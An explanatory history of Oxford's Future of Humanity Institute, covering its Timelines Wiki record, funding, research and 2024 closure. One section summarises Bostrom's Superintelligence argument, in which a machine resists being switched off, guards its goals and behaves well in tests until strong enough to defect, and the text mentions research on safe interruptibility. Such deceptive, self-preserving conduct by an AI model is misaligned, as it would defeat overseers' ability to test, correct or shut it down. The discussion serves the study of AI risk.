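# The History of the Future of Humanity Institute as Recorded in the Timelines Wiki

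## What were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Timelines Wiki page about it?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and remained its only director until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers used philosophy, mathematics and science to study questions that most academic departments did not, such as how likely human extinction is and how a machine more capable than any person might behave.

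FHI's central subject was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. FHI also had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have reason to worry about extinction because it would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones from existing.

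In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute listed all three among the ideas it had helped to start. The list also included AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), AI governance, and the unilateralist's curse, which is the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody.

FHI's research subjects changed a good deal over the years. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a web page that lists events in FHI's history by date, Bostrom described three streams of work at FHI's welcome event: human enhancement (using technology to improve people's minds and bodies), global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big-picture questions. Ten years later, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* listed four core areas,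 which no longer included enhancement: macrostrategy (the study of how present choices affect humanity's very long-run outcomes), technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety.

Within Oxford, FHI had two parent bodies, the Oxford Martin School (first called the James Martin 21st Century School) and the Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty). The philanthropist James Martin funded the School with a gift that Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* puts at over £70 million, and a small portion of the money went to FHI. The Faculty housed FHI and controlled its hiring and contracts. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the School's direct funding to 2012, after which FHI relied on other donors. The Faculty kept its control and used it from 2020 to halt FHI's hiring and fundraising.

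### Who wrote the timeline, and when

As FHI closed, its long-serving researcher Anders Sandberg wrote the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024; the Final Report). He presents it as an oral history from some of FHI's members and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Issa Rice, who hosts the Timelines Wiki, wrote the first version of its page about FHI (the timeline) in early 2018, when the institute was growing.

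Rice favors the timeline format because a person who knows little about a topic can add events in whatever order they turn up, and the result will still be chronological. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice compares this work to due diligence and complains that many people dive into a topic without learning the basic events first. Rice wrote only a small fraction of the wiki's timelines and credits Sebastian Sanchez with probably the majority.

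*Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, a public ledger of payments to people who write for the wiki and several related sites, shows that Alex Flint paid Rice $300, or $2 a row, for a 150-row version of the FHI page completed on 18 March 2018. Naik paid for most of the work in the ledger and also covers the wiki's hosting, which was $20 a month in 2018. Rice must have started the page at least several weeks before finishing it, because many of the footnotes date from 7 February, and an online bibliography dates Rice (2018), *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, to 2 February. On 18 March, Rice also shared the finished page on LessWrong, a discussion site with long-standing links to FHI. The post earned 11 points and no comments, according to the index at LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

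The last row of that version, as it stood in mid-March, is for a report on malicious uses of AI dated 20 February 2018. The April 2026 copy has 28 rows after that one. Their footnotes make it fairly clear when they were added, because editors normally record the day they looked up a web page they cite. Every dated footnote on those rows is from 13 September, 22 September or 15 December 2024. So somebody wrote up more than six years of FHI's history within about three months, starting five months after the institute closed. Rice, by contrast, had worked while FHI's website was live and its staff were still posting news.

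Who did this is less certain. Naik's ledger ends in March 2024, too early to help. The best clue is on the discussion page for a sister timeline about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. In *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Vipul (2024) reviewed additions by the user Hith on 30 September and 8 December 2024. The months match, but the reviews never mention the FHI page, so Hith is only a reasonable guess.

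In the reviews, Vipul found some of the MIRI text "a bit LLM-y", like something ChatGPT would write, with a "triumphalist PR tone", though he thought the problem was mostly tone, not substance. The FHI page has a similar tone, and not only in its new rows. In Timelines Wiki's text from about 10 March 2018, the row for the book *Human Enhancement* consisted of the title and the words "is published". It now has three sentences, one of which credits the book with deepening FHI's contributions to bioethics. A row about a 2016 workshop on AI safety and blockchain used to end with Rice's remark that it was unclear whether any output had resulted, which an editor has since cut.

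Others had edited the page in between. It has charts of Google searches and of mentions in books, with access dates of 16 and 20 February 2021. Sanchez probably added these, since Naik was then paying Sanchez about $3.33 a graph to add such charts across the wiki. The batch that Sanchez finished that March had 318 of them.

### What is on the page

The page opens with three sample questions, an experimental feature meant to give readers without a specific goal something to look for. The questions are what FHI did in its first ten years, which websites it ran, and who its early researchers were. Two of them include instructions to sort the table by its "Event type" column, but no column has that name any more. A later editor evidently changed the headings without updating the instructions.

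A table called "Big picture" comes next and divides the institute's history into four periods: before 2005, 2005–2011, 2011–2015 and 2021–2024. It has no entry for the second half of the 2010s.

The main table follows, with roughly 165 rows in five columns: year, month and date, category, domain, and details. The category is the kind of event ("Publication", "Staff", "Workshop", "Financial"), and the domain is in practice a short title for the row. Without the 28 late additions, the table has fewer than the 150 rows that Flint paid for. Either editors have removed some, or the ledger's figure included rows from other tables on the page.

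A list near the bottom of the page, written in the first person and clearly left over from 2018, describes what the timeline is still missing. The writer could not find any FHI achievements report later than the one ending in 2010, and wondered what had happened to a research agenda called "Applied epistemology". In another note, the writer asks when FHI turned towards machine learning, and whether that happened after it hired the researcher Owain Evans. These are good questions for someone studying an institute that is still open, but nobody has added one about FHI's closure.

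### The inclusion rules

Anyone using the table as a history needs to know what it was meant to include. Each kind of event has its own rule for inclusion, and some rules are stricter than others.

The timeline is meant to include only the most notable publications, usually those that FHI featured or outsiders discussed. This is sensible given how much FHI published, but it means that FHI partly determines the selection, and several rows are based on the institute's own page of selected publications. The staff criteria cover all research fellows and everyone in a leadership position, but not research assistants or the people who ran the office. Workshops and conferences count if FHI organised or hosted them, but not if its staff only attended or helped.

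The page includes donations of, "say, over $10,000", and allows for gifts of unknown size. For example, it lists an October 2014 note that thanks a donor called the Investling Group without stating an amount. It includes outside reviews of FHI if they are substantive, "judged by intuition", and press articles if they discuss FHI or Bostrom at length.

The page's rules exclude all advice to governments, on the grounds that FHI gave a lot of it and that it is hard to tell which occasions mattered. That may well be true, but the exclusion leaves a considerable gap, because influencing policy was one of FHI's purposes and the table mostly shows an institute that wrote papers and held meetings. Some advice still appears under other categories. A chapter on existential risk for the British government's chief scientific adviser is listed as a publication, and joint advice to a United Nations panel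 in 2019 is listed as a "Collaboration", a category that explicitly includes projects in which FHI "played a major role in advising".

The page has no rule covering dealings with the university. It has categories for Twitter accounts and domain registrations, but none that would naturally fit a dispute with the Faculty.

### One row, taken apart

For example, the row for the Whole Brain Emulation Workshop has 2007 in the year column, May 26–27 in the date column, "Workshop" as the category and the workshop's name as the domain. Whole brain emulation would mean copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain does. In the details column, an editor has written that FHI hosted the event, that it brought together experts in neuroscience, computational modelling and AI, and that it led to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Technical Roadmap*, which Sandberg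 and Bostrom published in 2008. The Roadmap has its own row further down.

Three footnotes support all this, and all of them cite FHI documents. One cites page 62 of the July 2007 achievements report. Another cites page 2 of a progress report from April 2007, a month before the workshop, so it can only have described the plan. The third is labeled only "Wayback Machine" (the Internet Archive's store of old web pages) and links to a saved PDF, which the timeline elsewhere uses as the source for FHI's 2008–2009 annual report.

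This sourcing is good for the basic facts, since an institute can be trusted to know when it held a workshop, and the July report came out within two months of the event. It is much weaker support for the editor's claim that the workshop established FHI's "ongoing influence in the brain emulation field", which would need a source outside FHI, preferably a neuroscientist. The footnotes are also grouped together, so a reader cannot tell which statement each one is supposed to support. It is safe to rely on such a row for the date, the event and the participants, but not for the editor's judgments.

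### The Google Scholar counts

The timeline also includes several outside measures of attention to FHI. Most are charts of Google searches, mentions in books and views of Wikipedia pages, but one is a table showing how many items in Google Scholar, Google's index of academic writing, mentioned "Future of Humanity Institute" each year. An editor recorded these counts on 14 December 2021. There were 16 for 2006, 50 for 2010, 113 for 2014, 230 for 2017 and 496 for 2020. The count fell in 2009 and 2012, then rose every year. Slightly more than half of the 2,279 mentions in the series are from its last three years.

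A thirtyfold rise is too large to be noise, and it shows that FHI's name became far more common in academic writing, but not why. A mention may be a citation of an FHI report, a line of thanks, an attack, or an author's affiliation, so some of the growth comes from FHI hiring more people who wrote more papers. The index also grew over the same years, and the table doesn't correct for that. However, the count misses papers that discuss Bostrom's arguments at length without naming the institute.

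The figures also do not track how well the institute was doing. Mentions rose by 40 per cent in 2020, the year the Faculty's freeze began. This is to be expected, because mentions reflect work begun a year or more earlier. The main table has only one row for 2020, about a paper on government measures against COVID-19.

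## How did a three-year project grow into an institute of forty people?

James Martin, whose gift paid for FHI, made his money in information technology, wrote more than 100 books and lived on a private island in Bermuda. He thought this century was "make or break" for humanity, and in the early 2000s he was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, heard of the plan through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff liked to say that Oxford seated Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner, where Bostrom won Martin over. This remains an anecdote, because Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

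The grant could pay a few people for three years. Timelines Wiki dates the founding to June 2005, and Sandberg came for his interview that July. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and knew Bostrom from the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans). He explained some neuroscience to a panel of philosophers, told them he could build websites, and started work in January 2006.

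The timeline lists three more research fellows that year: Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel, who both arrived in December. Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so one of the four may have been paid from another budget.

### Enhancement, catastrophes and two blogs

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Oxford's share was cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve memory, attention and reasoning. Sandberg says openly that FHI also used the project to give its staff room to work on questions they cared about more, while still producing the promised "deliverables".

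Some of the enhancement work was still good philosophy. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test", a check for status quo bias. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent. If they also think it would be bad to make people slightly less intelligent, they need a reason to believe that the present level is the best one. Without such a reason, their objection may be only a preference for the way things are. According to the timeline, Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 survey of cognitive enhancement had become FHI's most-cited article by 2011.

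The work on catastrophes led to a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković and published in September 2008. Its chapters cover dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and AI. Specialists had studied many of these separately, but hardly anyone treated them as one subject. FHI held a conference on the same theme that year, and Sandberg regards it as a milestone in building an academic community. AI was only one of several topics at the conference. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had been excited by the technology and then became terrified of it.

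Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, started it in November 2006 with FHI's support. The early list of contributors also included Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache. The blog later became Hanson's own, and LessWrong grew out of it in February 2009. FHI sponsored LessWrong but contributed little to it directly, according to the timeline. Many of FHI's later donors, recruits and critics came from the community that formed around the two blogs.

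Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg says that some of this was research on less relevant topics, done to pay the bills. Hiring was also constrained, because the appointment panels included Faculty members from outside FHI and candidates needed publications that those members could understand.

### The turn to AI

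By about 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement work. Sandberg says this was because existential risk and AI looked more urgent, and because the academic debate about enhancement had settled into a few fixed positions that further papers were unlikely to change.

Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, FHI's first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk there. FHI also surveyed the participants, whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2050, according to AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI. Most participants didn't expect human-level AI soon, but they were interested because it might be dangerous whenever it came.

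FHI then hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. An internal study group discussed Bostrom's drafts and also wrote its own papers. The finished book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, came out in the summer of 2014.

Its main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas, and not the other way round, because humans are more intelligent. A machine much more intelligent than we are might similarly decide what happens to us.
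2. A machine that reached roughly human level might not stay there for long. It could work on its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.
3. If this happened quickly, one machine or project could get so far ahead that nobody else would be able to stop it.
4. High intelligence would not make the machine benevolent. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.
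5. Machines with very different goals would still have reasons to do some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, because a machine with bad goals could see that it should cooperate until it was strong enough not to.
7. People therefore need to work out how to control such a machine before they build one.

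Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose job is to make paperclips. Harming people is not its goal, but it keeps improving itself and ends up converting the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The book opens with a fable in which some sparrows look for an owl egg, hoping to raise the owl as a helper, and put off working out how to tame it.

The fourth step shows only that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that it probably would. To conclude that disaster is likely, Bostrom also needs the fifth step and the claim that it is very hard to specify a goal that is safe to pursue without limit. The second and third steps can also fail independently of the others. If progress is gradual and many groups keep pace with each other, no single machine gets a decisive lead, although there may be other dangers.

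One objection came from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, who joined FHI in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that most of the benefits of very capable AI don't require a single agent with its own goals. A large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, could provide many of them, and companies would be more likely to build it. If Drexler is right, the instrumental convergence thesis applies to fewer systems than a reader of Bostrom would expect. But he could not rule out that someone would build agents anyway.

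*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. This was an extraordinary reception for a rather dense book by a philosopher, though praise from technology executives is evidence of the book's influence and only weak evidence that it is correct. Many AI practitioners still doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences, and in 2016 Armstrong and a DeepMind researcher presented a paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption.

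### Where the money came from

Sandberg gives these amounts for FHI's main sources of income:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m |
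| European Research Council | 2015 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3m |

As the second row shows, the School still supported FHI after its direct funding ended in 2012, by continuing to pay for the Future of Technology programme, which Bostrom directed and which worked closely with FHI. That programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation.

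Until 2015, most of FHI's income was tied to specific work, such as its research for Amlin. Insurers tend to rely on the same few models of catastrophes such as hurricanes, so an error in one model could hurt many companies at once. Amlin wanted to know how serious this risk was, and FHI spent several years studying it and devised a scoring system for it. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit". He also quotes a comment, apparently by an FHI colleague, from a LessWrong discussion about FHI's funding in 2011. The writer complained that FHI had too little private money, so it had to seek academic grants and do the less important work they required. The writer added that it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against FHI.

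Larger grants followed *Superintelligence* within a year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. According to a Future of Humanity Institute news post, much of the research staff of Bostrom's technology programme attended. The post also mentions a new funding programme, which that July awarded Bostrom $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy and gave Owain Evans a grant for research on how machines could infer human values. The European Research Council's grant was for research on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty, when "better safe than sorry" is too crude a rule.

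Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then became FHI's largest funder. Its first grant was $115,652 in 2016 for Piers Millett's work on biosecurity, followed by the general grant of 2017 and the very large one of 2018. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the 2018 grant as the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

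The 2018 award was worth roughly three times what the School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first decade, which was about £4.2 million (the first four rows of the table). Adding the 2017 grant and the two 2015 grants, converted at the rates of the time, brings the earlier total to about £8.5 million, and the 2018 award was still more than one and a half times that. These figures are rough and omit, for example, the EU's money for ENHANCE, because Sandberg doesn't say how much it was.

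"Up to" also matters here, because the donors committed only £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. The funder's page gives a slightly higher maximum, £13,428,434 over three years. When that page was last updated, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 and made the remainder conditional on successful hiring. That condition proved to be a problem, and much of the money was never spent.

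### What the new money changed

Sandberg writes that "generous and unrestricted funding" left FHI free to expand its research in whatever ways it thought would make the most difference. This is a fair description of the 2017 grant, which was for general support. The 2018 award was less restrictive than Amlin's contract but was still for specific purposes. According to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other philanthropic body, the largest parts of the award were for a training programme, biosecurity researchers and work on AI governance.

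Sandberg also says that staff could now set up their own groups within FHI, such as a biosafety team, the Global Priorities Project (which studied how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks) and a group on population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. But according to the timeline, the last two began in 2014, before Open Philanthropy had given FHI anything, and the Leverhulme Trust supported the population ethics group. FHI had turned to AI even earlier. So I would say that the new donors let FHI hire whole teams for subjects it had already chosen, without first having to present the work as insurance research or conventional philosophy.

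### An example of the method: natural extinction

When a question seemed too vague to answer, FHI often looked for a number that could at least rule some answers out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did this for the chance that natural causes will drive humanity extinct.

The paper bases its argument on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has already survived for about 200,000 years. A high natural risk would have made this very unlikely, whatever the hazards were. Adding up the probabilities of individual hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would be less reliable because those probabilities are very uncertain and the list may be incomplete.

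If the risk of natural extinction is a constant m per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is exp(−200,000m). We can rule out every value of m that makes this chance less than one in a million. The limit is where 200,000m equals the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, which gives m ≈ 0.000069. This is about 1 in 14,500, and the paper's bound is "less than one in 14,000". A less demanding standard, which rules out only values that make our survival less likely than one in ten, gives 1 in 87,000. Applying the same standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives 1 in 870,000.

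The "one in a million" is the chance that we would have survived this long if the risk were that high. How likely the risk is to be that high also depends on what we believed beforehand.

A more serious worry is that nobody can observe their own extinction. If a species takes a long time to develop science, every species that does this calculation will find that it has a long history of survival, even if nearly all the others died out. This observer selection bias could make the past look much safer than it was.

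Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much the bias matters with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest model, this happens by chance, with the same probability each year, and the bias is small. Even if the ability is almost impossibly rare, the chance of our track record rises only from exp(−mt) to (1 + mt)exp(−mt), where t is the 200,000 years. Near the original bound this is about a fifteenfold increase, but the exponential falls so quickly that raising m by about 20 per cent cancels it. The bound therefore moves from roughly 1 in 14,500 to 1 in 12,000.

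The intuitive reason is that in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must have done so quickly. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, typical observers would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, but ours is 200 times as long.

In two other models, the ability becomes more likely over time or requires several steps, and the bias can be larger. The fourth model can break the argument. It assumes that science always takes exactly the same time. If that time is 195,000 years, then anybody doing this calculation must have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years are evidence about the risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be compatible with surviving those 5,000 years.

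The paper rejects this model as implausible because nearly all biological and cultural change involves some chance. I think this is right. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years, the chance that observers ever appear is exp(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the point.) Anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that some species might develop science unusually early.

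A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 is about 0.7 per cent per century, and the stricter figures are far lower. The bound doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or anything else our ancestors did not face, and the paper doesn't estimate those risks. The bound therefore supports the view that the main dangers are now man-made only if you already put the man-made risk above a fraction of a per cent per century. Most people at FHI put it much higher.

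### Forty people

FHI made two major additions shortly before the 2018 award. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program (GovAI). FHI's researchers had come to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use it, and they might not if they were racing each other. GovAI studied such problems, including China's AI policy, public opinion about AI and ways to share the profits from it. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021.

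The Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. FHI had plenty of job applicants, but the staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their work to anyone else's. The programme therefore gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to explore. Also in 2018, FHI launched scholarships for Oxford doctoral students in fields including law, engineering, medicine and zoology. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another £1,298,023 for future research scholars.

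At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. Its offices in Littlegate House were most crowded around October 2019, when people fitted desks into every available space and stood through research meetings. Most contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of the people it hired. He defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual candidates at a university where firing people was "basically impossible".

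Ord's *The Precipice*, the first book about existential risk for a wide audience, came out in March 2020. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with nearly all of the danger coming from human activity. FHI celebrated the book with a party at an Oxford college on 6 March. Its biosafety team had already noticed the coronavirus outbreak and was advising colleagues to prepare to work from home. The country was in lockdown two weeks after the party.

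## Why did Oxford close the institute?

Oxford has never explained the closure in detail, so most of the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the Faculty's account is almost entirely missing. But the order of events is much less disputed, and it rules out some of the simpler explanations.

### From friction to closure

Several former staff told Asterisk that relations with the Faculty got worse after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. FHI was growing fast at the time and eventually became larger than the Faculty. Most of FHI's staff were not philosophers.

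In 2019 FHI's staff brainstormed "existential risks" to the institute in a shared Google document, which apparently stayed private, and voted on each other's suggestions. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) reports that many people suggested some version of trouble with the administration, and that a hiring freeze was among the specific possibilities. Somebody else worried that too much of FHI's research would sit in private Google documents and have no wider impact, and that suggestion got ten votes.

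The freeze began in late 2020. FHI could no longer raise money or hire anyone, including research scholars, unless it negotiated an exception. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and Sandberg says it did so to escape the Faculty's restrictions. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to FHI staff, Oxford reacted badly to this.

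Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He explained why in a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with FHI's staff and some outside allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and says it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

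Meanwhile FHI was shrinking, and by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

For a few months, help seemed to be coming from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He planned to give heavily to longtermist causes, and FHI staff were among the many people who flew to and from his base in the Bahamas that summer. FTX collapsed in late 2022, and it turned out that Bankman-Fried had swindled its customers. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism, and of FHI with it.

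On 9 January 2023, Sandberg tweeted Bostrom's apology for a 1996 email. Bostrom, then 23, had sent it to the Extropians' mailing list as part of a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. As an example, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. He published the email himself because he had learned that Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, was about to do so.

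In the apology, Bostrom completely repudiated the email. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability, and that this is deeply unfair. He said he did not have the expertise to judge whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive".

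The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. For about seven months he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff who wanted to know what would happen to the institute reportedly got no answer, because the university considered this a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

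Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April.

### Slow administration and the freeze

FHI attributed its closure to the Faculty's bureaucracy. In its closing statement, it complained of "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation". In the best-known example, FHI needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford".

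A more serious example comes from the pandemic. FHI researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned people about a second wave. Philanthropists offered to fund this, but the expansion never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. Nobody can say how much the forecasts would have helped, since governments might have ignored them.

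The largest sum at stake was Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. FHI left much of it unspent because the Faculty was slow to hire and then stopped hiring.

This shows that the Faculty was slow, but not that anyone there wanted to get rid of FHI. Kulveit himself blamed a mismatch between how fast the crisis moved and how fast universities process grants. The freeze is better evidence of hostility, because somebody had to decide to impose it. Every former staff member who spoke to Asterisk believed the Faculty intended the freeze and several related measures to stifle FHI's work. They may be right, but they inferred the motive mostly from the effects.

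Whatever the motive, a hiring freeze was unusually dangerous for FHI because its staff were on two- and three-year contracts. If people left when their contracts ended and nobody replaced them, a freeze that began in late 2020 would have removed most of the staff by late 2023, when the Faculty made its decision about those who remained. In his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The ban on fundraising probably did less harm, at least at first, since FHI already had more money than it could spend.

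### What Oxford said

The university told Asterisk that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the research team in a second statement, which the philosophy blog Daily Nous obtained. That statement appears in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Neither statement explains what was wrong with FHI's structure.

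Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Only Bostrom has reported this, but Oxford has not contradicted him, and FHI's own account partly supports this explanation. Sandberg attributes the large unspent portion of the 2018 grant to both the freeze and the Faculty's "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring". Both sides seem to accept that the Faculty struggled to administer an institute of FHI's size. FHI's supporters would reply that Oxford could have found more administrators for a group that brought in the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

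Lack of capacity is a reasonable explanation for the freeze, which began soon after FHI reached its maximum size, but a worse one for the closure. By late 2023 FHI was much smaller and should have been easier to manage, although losing Singh had left the Faculty with more of the work.

Oxford also remained interested in the subject. Within four months it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty and promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI. This is a guess, but the announcement suggests that the Faculty was willing to host such work if it could start again with different people.

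### FHI's own part in it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run FHI for four years from 2011 and became the founding executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. After the closure he wrote, as quoted in Asterisk, that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with the Faculty was probably the largest single cause of the closure. In his view, an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. FHI instead fought over things that had little to do with its ideas, including fonts and expensive cups, and used up goodwill that it later needed.

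For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they tried to do. He began meeting the man once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper process or told the right person beforehand. By skipping these steps, FHI had been creating a lot of extra work for the administrator. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and on one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

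FHI's other offences were mostly minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. The university may have been petty too. According to one story in the LessWrong discussion, it told FHI to remove some plants because it could not commit to watering them.

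Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. He argued that Bostrom's refusal to compromise had kept FHI original for longer than any comparable institution, and that centres which gave in to such pressures had produced much less interesting work. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that FHI could have kept its intellectual independence while being far more cooperative about its host's procedures. Another former member of the operations staff divided the blame differently but thought Ó hÉigeartaigh's first-hand experience deserved weight. Habryka later became more sympathetic to a two-sided account after talking privately to other people from FHI.

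Ó hÉigeartaigh's general point is persuasive, since using Outlook seems unlikely to have harmed anyone's philosophical work. But he left about five years before the freeze. He accepts that by then the two sides may have been too frustrated with each other for monthly meetings to help, and that Oxford behaved very badly at times.

However, people from FHI later made similar criticisms, including Cotton-Barratt in his letter. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership overrode signs that something was wrong. She said stubbornness may be good in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment.

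Sandberg concedes much of this in the Final Report, under the heading "Where we failed". He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", and that it several times made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. He adds that FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew and delegated too little, which Cotton-Barratt also complained about. These admissions count for more than most of the testimony because Sandberg is loyal to FHI and blames the Faculty elsewhere in the report.

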